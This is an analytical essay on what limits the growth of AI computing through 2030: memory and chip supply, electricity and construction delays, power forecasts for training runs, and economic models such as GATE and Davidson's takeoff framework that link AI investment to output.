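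Shortages are also profitable for memory makers. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. At that margin, selling 10% more memory would reduce its profit if the extra supply pushed prices down by more than about 7%, even without counting the cost of a new factory. With only three large producers, each has some reason to limit supply, although a company that limits it too much will lose customers to the other two.

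Suppliers also plan for less demand than their buyers forecast. According to Patel, Nvidia plans for slightly less than the AI laboratories say they need, and its own suppliers plan for even less. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each cut their customer's forecast by 10%, Zeiss builds for only 66% of what the laboratories want. This caution is somewhat sensible, because buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need. TSMC also favours makers of ordinary processors when it allocates capacity, because it considers their demand more stable.

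### What money can speed up

High prices and firm commitments reduce these risks, and there is good evidence that suppliers respond to them. Nvidia got its large share of TSMC's capacity partly by placing non-cancellable orders earlier than Google or Amazon did. SK Hynix's agreements with 14 major customers typically run for five years and let prices move with the market within an agreed range, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). ASML's customers are already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. The company raised its production plans after memory makers and TSMC showed it long-term commitments from their own customers.

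Money can also bring some capacity forward. Micron bought an existing factory in Taiwan instead of waiting for a new one, and ASML sells upgrades that let older machines process more wafers. But paying twice as much in 2026 cannot make a factory due to open in 2028 open in 2027. Five-year contracts also leave suppliers with some of the risk, because a factory lasts longer than five years and a customer in financial trouble may try to renegotiate.

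Until new capacity opens, much of the extra spending raises prices instead of output. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capex in 2026. If the price of memory doubled again and nothing else changed, the same hardware would cost 30% more. A company that raised its capex by 70%, the hyperscalers' recent trend, would then get only 31% more hardware (1.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.31). If the price tripled, it would get only 6% more. Better chip designs would add computing power in both cases, but the company would reach its borrowing limit with far fewer chips than it could have bought at current prices.

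The new factories could reverse this. Several large memory plants and TSMC's extra 3-nanometre factory should open in 2027 and 2028, when many analysts expect growth in AI capex to slow. If demand is weaker by then, memory makers will have to cut prices, and AI companies will be able to keep adding compute on a flat budget.

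## How much electricity and construction can be supplied

AI chips need buildings and electricity, and many analysts expect electricity to run short first. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes as its premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Fortune (2025) contrasts the fragile American grid with China, where the technology analyst Rui Ma found that people at the country's AI hubs took energy for granted. But *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a 2025 essay by Ho, Edelman and colleagues included in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

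The disagreement is largely about how quickly supply can grow. AI companies can afford to pay far more for power than they do now, but some of what they need takes years to arrive no matter how much they pay.

### From one gigawatt to chips, dollars and a power bill

AI chips use less than half of the electricity that a data centre draws. Epoch AI breaks down the rest for sites built around Nvidia's GB200 systems, which are among the main hardware in use in 2026. Ordinary processors and other parts inside the server raise the power needed to 1.53 times what the AI chips use. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4 when the site is at its busiest:

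1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

Nvidia rates each AI chip in these systems at about 1,200 watts, so each chip needs about 2.9 kilowatts from the site's supply, and

1 GW ÷ 2.93 kW ≈ 340,000 chips

Each of these chips does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the site has the computing power of roughly 860,000 H100s. A single training run using the whole site for 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 12 times as much as Grok 4's.

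Published capacities often count only the power used by computing equipment, known as IT power, and leave out cooling and electrical losses. A site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.4 GW from its suppliers at peak and holds about 480,000 chips.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a site costs $41 billion per gigawatt, including $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power connections. The other $28 billion is for equipment, because he assumes that only about 70% of the site's capacity runs AI chips, at $40 million per megawatt. If AI chips used all the capacity, the equipment would cost $40 billion and the whole site $53 billion, close to Patel's estimate of $50 billion.

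The site would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI used for data centres in its 2024 study, the electricity would cost about $760 million. Repaying $41 billion at 10% interest would cost $8.9 billion a year, assuming the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20. Electricity is therefore about 8% of the combined annual cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by only about 8%.

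### Why AI companies can outbid other users

If the finished site stands idle for lack of power, the capital tied up in it costs the owner about $740 million a month, much more than the electricity would cost. A developer could pay twice the normal electricity price for a year and roughly break even if this got the site running one month earlier.

Developers can also afford to build their own power plants. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture 95% of its carbon emissions. Nobody has used such equipment at scale. For a one-gigawatt data centre, the plant would cost $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion, or 2 to 6% of the cost of the data centre. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators, but even three times the cheaper price would add only about 7% to the cost of the data centre.

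The study estimated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, rising to 40% by 2030 because a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power. It projected that a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power by then, while each unit of computing power would need a quarter as much electricity. So far, power use per dollar seems to have fallen instead. An H100 cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt it needed, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $40,000 per kilowatt for AI equipment. His figure also includes networking and storage, which exaggerates the increase, but it gives no sign that electricity has become a larger part of the cost.

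Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. SemiAnalysis argues that grid limits are pushing the largest buyers to generate electricity on site. Some sites run independently of the grid, while others combine their own generators with a grid connection. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has included rules for such combinations in a connection process called Batch Zero.

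Data centres could also use less electricity when demand peaks. Grids have to meet demand in a few peak hours each year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth at full power. At the $11 billion a year that OpenAI earned per gigawatt in 2025, the lost computing time would be worth less than $30 million per gigawatt. But training runs need steady power, and Ostrovsky points out that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

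### Delays that money shortens only partly

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. The construction and delivery times in the table come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, except for the data centre's construction time. That comes from Epoch AI (2025), which found that building one can take two years or less.

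| What the site needs | Time | What extra money can do |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission line | About 10 years | Little, because political disputes cause much of the delay |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years on average | Pay for a plant that supplies the site directly |
| Power station above 3 GW | About 5 years | Pay for several smaller plants |
| Transformer | Up to 2 years | Secure an earlier place in the queue |
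| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years to build | Outbid other buyers for equipment |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years or less | Pay for more workers and longer shifts |

A data centre can therefore be ready years before the grid can supply it. Stonepeak, an infrastructure investor campaigning for faster permits, reports in *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* that 2,600 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections and that Google has warned of delays of up to 12 years. The 2,600 GW total exaggerates the shortage, since it is more than twice the combined capacity of all US power plants and many of the projects will never be built. But serious projects still have to wait behind speculative ones.

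On-site gas avoids this wait but requires turbines, and Latitude Media reports a backlog of orders for them. An AI company that pays more can take another buyer's place in the queue, but manufacturers would have to expand their factories to produce more turbines. Like the makers of memory chips, they could be left with idle capacity if the boom ended. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, sees new gas pipelines as another possible obstacle. Solar panels avoid both problems, but batteries that discharge within a few hours can't keep a data centre running through a long spell of bad weather.

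The United States has expanded gas-fired capacity rapidly before, adding a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Coal plants could also produce more because they run at about half their capacity, but using them would conflict with the climate pledges of the largest cloud companies.

Skilled workers are easier to attract with money, at least for a few years. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* counts 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in the United States, and expects high pay to draw enough of them from other work. Many would have to move, because Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 GW of new capacity over seven years, or about 26 GW a year. At $11 billion per gigawatt, the buildings alone would cost about $290 billion a year, more than three times the $85 billion a year that the United States recently spent on data-centre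 construction. Higher wages can bring in electricians from housing or factories, but training new ones takes years.

Getting permits depends even less on money. Anthropic blames years of delay on a patchwork of regulatory processes in the United States, where electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. Regulators and neighbours may also object to quick sources of power such as xAI's turbines in Memphis. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that worsens respiratory disease, rose sharply nearby. CNA reports that some localities have become more reluctant to host data centres.

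Electricity bills are another reason people oppose data centres, though the evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. Wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, while some observers blamed the grid operator's flawed forecasts. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices often rose less than the national average in the states with the highest concentrations of data centres. A developer that pays for its own plants and power lines can protect its neighbours from higher bills, but it still needs their permission to build.

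### Forecasts for a run, a country and the world

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how much power the largest AI training run would need in 2030, starting from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW. If compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power required by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer runs by three. The power needed would therefore grow 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200-fold, to around 6 GW.

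It then estimated how much power a developer could get. For a run at one site the answer was 1 to 5 GW, based on companies' plans and utilities' forecasts. Northern Virginia's nearly 300 data centres, the largest cluster in the country, had only 5 GW between them and might reach 10 GW by 2030. For a run spread over several sites, Epoch AI started with about 40 GW of capacity at American data centres of all kinds. Growing 15% a year, this would reach 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and used 80% of its share for training, it would have

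30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

The range was 2 to 45 GW, allowing for uncertainty about growth rates and current capacity. The study assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, but suggested that a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more.

AI's share of capacity has grown faster than this calculation assumed. North America had about 3 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2023, and the study's numbers imply growth of 47% a year, to about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip sold worldwide by then would have taken about 30 GW. If half of those chips were in the United States, they would have needed 15 GW, half of the study's forecast for 2030. Some chips had not yet been installed, so the capacity running was lower. The forecast for data centres of all kinds has been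 more accurate. Growth of 15% a year from 40 GW in 2024 gives 53 GW in 2026, close to the 57 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh reports.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts the power that the largest training run will require in 2030. It divides growth in training compute by improvements in chip efficiency and increases in the length of runs. For example, if compute grows 4.5x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.15x, then

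growth in power = 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8x a year

With different assumptions, Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that the power drawn by the largest training runs will grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW per run in 2030. They do not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and they warn that the upper end may be infeasible. They also consider it plausible that AI data centres will need more than 100 GW worldwide in 2030, including more than 50 GW in the United States.

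In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power if past trends in the growth of individual machines continue. They thought companies could probably get the chips and capital for such a machine but might run short of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

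| Forecast | What it covers | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One run at one US site, 2030 | 1–5 GW | Company plans and utility forecasts |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One run across several US sites, 2030 | 2–45 GW | One developer's share of forecast supply |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest run, 2030 | 4–16 GW | Trends in demand |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Largest supercomputer, 2030 | 9 GW | Trends in demand |
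| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | All AI in the United States, 2030 | Over 50 GW | Chip output, capex and other forecasts |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | All AI in the United States, end of the decade | Up to 100 GW | Trends in demand |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | All AI worldwide, 2030 | Over 100 GW | Chip output, capex and other forecasts |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | All new US data-centre capacity over seven years | 183 GW | Developers' projects |

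Van Nieuwerburgh's total includes data centres that do no AI work, so it is less extreme than it looks beside the other figures. Growing from 57 to 240 GW in seven years means growing about 23% a year, within the 10 to 30% that Epoch AI thought in 2024 was achievable. But if the new sites ran at 60% of capacity on average, they would use 110 GW, almost a quarter of the electricity the United States generated in 2023.

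### The largest sites in late 2026

Single sites have already reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1.04 GW of IT power in November. With cooling and losses, the site may need almost 1.5 GW at peak. The next largest by IT power are Colossus 2, at about 0.95 GW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 0.82 GW. In April, Epoch AI had put Abilene's operating capacity at only 0.3 GW.

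If the record for IT power at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 5 GW, the top of the range, in the autumn of 2028. Current plans suggest that growth may be slower. Ostrovsky reports that the first phase of a new Meta data centre should open by early 2028 with 1.7 GW. On the trend, the record would be about 2.7 GW by then, although another site could be larger than Meta's.

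China's experience shows that a country can have plentiful electricity and still lack the chips to use it. Stonepeak says China added power capacity at about eight times the American rate in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

For American developers, the largest training run may outgrow the largest site within two years. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 could complete a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run grows 5x a year from Grok 4, it will reach that size at about the same time. Doubling the length of the run would delay this limit by only about five months, after which a developer would need more than one site to stay on the trend.

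### Training across several sites

Developers can split a training run among data centres that draw on different local grids. In training, a model processes data in batches and updates its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each one. Each data centre can hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch. The data centres then combine their results and update their copies before starting the next batch. They can be on different grids because they exchange data only once per batch. Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, although the distance between them isn't public.

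Distance slows training less than one might expect. Epoch AI's 2024 study imagined an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting the main American sites. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel around it, and each update would need two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for

300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

With 60 million tokens in each batch, that would be enough for a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far larger than anyone could power.

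The amount of data sent between sites is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each update would take about five seconds through a single modern network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can raise this limit by using many switches at once and laying more fibre, which costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected links between sites to allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. In 2025 it outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but concluded that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

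Splitting a training run this way removes the need for 10 GW at a single site, which is more than any American power plant can produce. But it doesn't reduce the total power the country has to supply. Most AI compute also goes to experiments and inference, which developers can already spread across many sites.

The national total will be hard to increase at the current pace. If American AI data centres needed 15 GW at the end of 2025 and doubled their demand every year, they would need 480 GW by the end of 2030, about as much as all American power plants generated on average in 2023. If chips became 1.4x more efficient each year, compute could grow 2.5x a year with power growing about 1.8x. The United States would then have to add about 12 GW for AI in 2026, 21 GW in 2027, 38 GW in 2028 and 67 GW in 2029. By comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 26 GW a year for data centres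 of every kind, and the gas boom of the 2000s averaged 25 GW a year. Compute in the United States could therefore keep growing at this rate until about 2028. After that, the country would have to add power much faster than either of those rates, or developers would have to put more of their data centres abroad.

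## Models that combine the limits

Limits on power, chips, capital and revenue would each end rapid growth at a different date. The simplest way to combine them is to estimate the largest training run each limit would allow and take the smallest result. This method assumes that AI's success doesn't affect any of the limits. In economic models, by contrast, AI adds to output and part of the extra output pays for more AI, so the ceiling on spending rises as AI improves.

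### Taking the lowest limit

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. Few technologies have grown that fast. Mobile phone adoption peaked at about 2x a year in the 1980s, and genome sequencing at 3.3x between 2008 and 2015. Besides power and chips, Epoch AI considered two limits that have little to do with money: the supply of training data and the minimum time each training step takes.

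The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected that to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available. After allowing for differences in quality and for using the same data more than once, the study put the supply in 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. A common rule of thumb turns this into compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, so

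training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

This gives 5 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, close to Epoch AI's own range. Because the calculation squares the number of tokens, ten times as much data supports a run with a hundred times as much compute.

The limit on time, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, exists because some training steps have to happen in order. A model passes each batch of data through its layers one after another, then works backwards through them before updating its parameters. Extra chips cannot shorten this sequence below a certain time, and larger models need longer sequences. Developers can put more tokens in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens help less and less. A large run therefore needs many batches, and only so many fit into nine months. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that this would cap runs at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The cap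 may be lower. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on an economic model, cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph in which delays and data movement become severe limits somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, by Epoch AI's 2024 estimates |
|---|---|
| Power at one US site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
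| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Growth of 4x a year would lead to a run of this size by 2030, so Epoch found that the trend could just about continue. The run would need 6 GW of power, and Epoch estimated that 8 GW would be available.

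Taking the lowest of several central estimates tends to be too optimistic when the estimates are uncertain. If four independent limits each had an 80% chance of allowing a training run, the chance that all four would allow it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice the limits are related. A boom that pays for power plants also pays for chip factories, and a developer that trains for longer needs less power and fewer chips for the same run.

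Both the trend and the limits have changed since 2024. If the compute used for the largest training run grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it will pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 and reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ by mid-2030. The mid-2030 figure is above the study's central estimate for chips and near the top of its range for power. But the study's power assumptions now look low, because they implied that the largest AI developer would have about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI.

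The 2024 study noted that a run on this scale would depend on developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not analyse whether they would.

### Extrapolating investment as well

*AI in 2030*, published a year later, includes investment but mostly extrapolates it. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, or growth of 4x a year. It examines whether money, data, hardware and energy could keep up, and finds no compelling reason why any of them should stop the trend.

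The main change from 2024 is that Epoch AI expects developers to overcome a shortage of training text. Datasets for general-purpose models had been growing 2.7x a year, and good human-written text may run short. But models that reason through problems can produce some of their own training data. They attempt many problems, and developers train them further on the attempts that succeed, so compute partly replaces human-written text. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

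The study justifies the investment by pointing to the revenue of AI laboratories, which had been tripling every year. At that rate, revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Revenue has kept up that pace so far, and one more tripling would take the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic from about $135 billion to about $400 billion.

The argument is partly circular. Epoch AI expects growing investment to produce better models, and expects the value of those models to attract that investment. Both can be true only if each round of investment produces enough value to persuade people to fund the next, and extrapolation can't show whether it will.

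### GATE: from investment to output and back

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) models the whole cycle by simulating the world economy from 2025 onwards. A hypothetical "social planner" divides output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI hardware, and research into better chips and algorithms. The planner chooses the split that gives households the most benefit from consumption over time.

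Investment first buys compute, at a price that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Let x be the compute added per year as a multiple of the existing stock. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, the cost of each unit compared with its normal price is

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Adding half the existing stock in a year costs about 3.8 times the normal price per unit. Adding the whole stock again costs 10 times the normal price, and adding twice the stock costs 39 times. Raising the rate of expansion from 100% to 200% a year therefore takes nearly eight times as much money. The 2 in the formula represents the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory, and the exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that chip supply is harder to expand quickly than other kinds of capital.

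These adjustment costs look too high for the pace of growth in recent years. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If 30% of the stock also needed replacing, as GATE assumes, the formula implies that buyers paid about 18 times the normal price. They paid large premiums, but far smaller than that.

The 30% figure comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. It is close to the 25% yearly loss of value that Wachter and Wachter assume. At a 30% rate, the planner must keep replacing chips to maintain the stock.

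GATE also limits how much compute the planet can use, because computation produces heat:

usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ C)

GATE limits the usable part of the physical compute stock, Q, with a cap, C, of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Epoch AI derived the cap from the best efficiency that conventional chips might reach and an energy budget equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth receives. Nearly all of the stock is usable when Q is far below C, and half is usable when Q equals C. Twenty million H100s running nonstop at full speed would perform about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, less than one 100-millionth of the cap, so the cap has no effect this decade. GATE has no separate limits for electricity or chip factories. The adjustment cost has to represent both, and the paper lists them as a subject for later versions.

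GATE multiplies physical compute by the efficiency of algorithms to get "effective compute", which determines how much work AI can automate. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of chips already in use, but better hardware adds to it only once someone buys the new chips. The model ranks all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate. AI can do the hardest task after a training run of about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a figure based on Cotra's 2020 report and uncertain by several orders of magnitude in either direction. Automation begins about six orders of magnitude below that point, and each further tenfold increase in effective compute automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Developers can partly replace training with inference, since a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

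AI systems add to the human workforce, which raises output. The planner can then invest more without reducing consumption. More compute automates more tasks, and the cycle continues until AI can do every task.

### How far to believe the result

With its default settings, GATE immediately allocates about 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 24%, or $25 trillion for 2025. The model's planner spends this money years before AI produces much. Its plan accounts for AI eventually doing work for which the world now pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, so reaching that point sooner is worth an enormous sum.

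Actual AI capex was only approaching 1% of world output in 2026. The model also predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, call extremely unlikely. The hosts of a podcast that reviewed the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were astonished by the same number. Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions and says they are useful for understanding how the main forces interact.

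To make the results more realistic, Potlogea and Ho first reduced the planner's returns from research, since real companies capture only part of the benefit of theirs. This barely changed initial investment. When the planner also faced a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even when they further assumed that workers could not move from automated tasks to others, growth reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

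The researchers do not know why real investment is so much lower than their model recommends. Investors may expect taxes or regulation, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or see an error in the model's assumptions about AI. The researchers still treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, to be weighed against AI's possible harms.

That inference is weak, because much of the gap comes from how GATE represents the investment decision. Its planner can direct a fifth of world output into chips without persuading lenders. It also counts benefits to everyone, whereas an investor counts only what customers will pay. GATE has no interest rates, wages or prices, as the paper acknowledges, so it cannot show at what point investors would refuse to provide more money. It estimates how much AI investment would be worthwhile for the world if full automation were certain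 to arrive, not how much anyone could raise.

Critics have also called GATE too cautious. It leaves out any speedup AI might bring to science and technology outside computing, and it does not allow software to improve explosively without more hardware. These omissions could make its growth forecasts too low, but the investment it projects would be no easier to finance.

### Models with simpler investment rules

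An earlier model treats investors as followers instead of planners. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, where

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

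Spending on the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on compute and what share of that compute the run uses. While the share is small, it can rise quickly. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute at first grows about 5x a year, then slows to about 2.5x a year once the share can't rise any further. At an average of about 3.2x a year, the 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

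A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens this to 12 years. Davidson then lets AI automate part of the research and raise GDP, which shortens it to five. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, separates the two effects. AI can attract more investment through its economic impact, and it can make compute cheaper by speeding up hardware research. The five-year result combines both effects with faster software research, so it does not show how much of the shortening comes from extra investment alone.

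Investors in Davidson's simulation increase their spending gradually until AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work, then "wake up" and invest much faster. This is more realistic than assuming a planner who spends a fifth of world output from the start, but the result depends on where the modeller puts the threshold. Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive work is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, although he uses the same estimates of the compute required. He attributes the difference partly to a higher maximum for spending on the largest training run.

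Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an even simpler rule: the economy saves a fixed share of its output and invests some of that in AI workers. They ask when this would produce "explosive" growth, meaning more than 30% a year. If c is the cost in dollars of the hardware needed to do one average worker's job, the saving rate s must satisfy

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

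They estimate c at about $15,000 by dividing the computation the human brain might perform by the computation a dollar buys. The required saving rate is then 20%, about what Western countries have historically saved.

| Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

In their model, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers. At an ordinary saving rate of 20%, that is 14% of output, several times the share that the American build-out takes today. The calculation assumes that AI hardware loses much less than 30% of its value a year. If it loses 30%, as in GATE, the required saving rate rises from 20% to about 32%. Few Western countries save that much, though some East Asian countries have.

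Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and the extra AI workers it produces reduce growth only slightly. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains the mechanism these models share. In today's economy, people are the scarce input because investment can multiply machines but not workers. If machines can do everything workers do, investment can multiply both, and growth speeds up. Korinek assumes that robots will be able to do all physical work soon after AI can do all mental work. Without that assumption, people remain scarce in physical jobs and growth speeds up less.

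| Model | How it determines investment | Share of output for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Assumes that developers will pay | Not modelled |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Continues the trend and compares it with expected revenue | A $200 billion cluster, near 1% of US GDP |
| GATE | A planner maximises the benefit to households | 15–24% of world output at the start |
| Davidson | Investors follow a rule and speed up after a threshold | Rises during the simulation |
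| Erdil and Besiroglu | A fixed saving rate | About 14% in their main example |

### A fixed share of a growing economy

The effect of faster growth on a spending ceiling is easy to calculate. World output is about $120 trillion a year. Suppose AI spending starts at 1% of that, can reach at most 5%, or $6 trillion, and grows 2.4x a year, like recent US spending on compute. Price-performance improves 1.3x a year.

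| Growth of world output | Time until spending reaches 5% | Ceiling after ten years | Growth in compute bought each year at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9 years | $8 trillion | 1.34x |
| 10% | 2.1 years | $16 trillion | 1.43x |
| 20% | 2.3 years | $37 trillion | 1.56x |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $83 trillion | 1.69x |

The ceiling rises by a third in a decade if output keeps growing 3% a year, and almost 14-fold if output grows 30% a year. According to Potlogea and Ho, Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. If he is right and the same holds for the world, AI would add less than $0.2 trillion to the ceiling.

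Even explosive economic growth of 30% a year would not sustain the present trend. It would delay spending from reaching 5% of GDP by only about eight months, because spending that grows 2.4x a year would still far outpace the economy. For spending to keep growing 2.4x a year at a constant share of GDP, the economy would have to grow 140% a year. Faster economic growth therefore matters mainly after spending reaches the 5% ceiling, when it determines whether the compute bought each year grows by a third or by two thirds.

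### Why the feedback may be weak

Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much the rest of the economy gains from the tasks it can. GATE includes this effect. Suppose that AI provides unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks and that workers move to the remaining ones. With GATE's default settings, the economy's effective labour is then multiplied by

(1 − f)^−2.54

This is about 2.5 when AI does 30% of tasks, 5.8 at 50% and almost 350 at 90%. If workers cannot move, the figures are only 1.7, 2.9 and 35. Most of the gain comes near the end of automation, when few bottlenecks remain. An economy in which AI does half of all tasks very cheaply but cannot care for patients or repair pipes would be much richer, but it might grow quickly for only a few years.

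Potlogea and Ho found these bottlenecks weaker than they had expected, because growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. That growth depends on how fast automation spreads. Multiplying effective labour by 2.5 within five years adds about 20% a year, but the same gain over 30 years adds 3%.

Slow adoption could delay the feedback further. GATE does not model how long businesses take to adopt new technology, and Davidson's framework omits the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. He counts a task as one that AI could "readily" automate if a business could profitably make the change within a year by making it a priority, but many businesses have other priorities. If AI could do 30% of tasks but employers used it for only a tenth of those, the formula gives a gain of 8% instead of 150%. Builders would already have paid for the compute to train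 the more capable system, but that system would have produced little extra output to pay for the next one.

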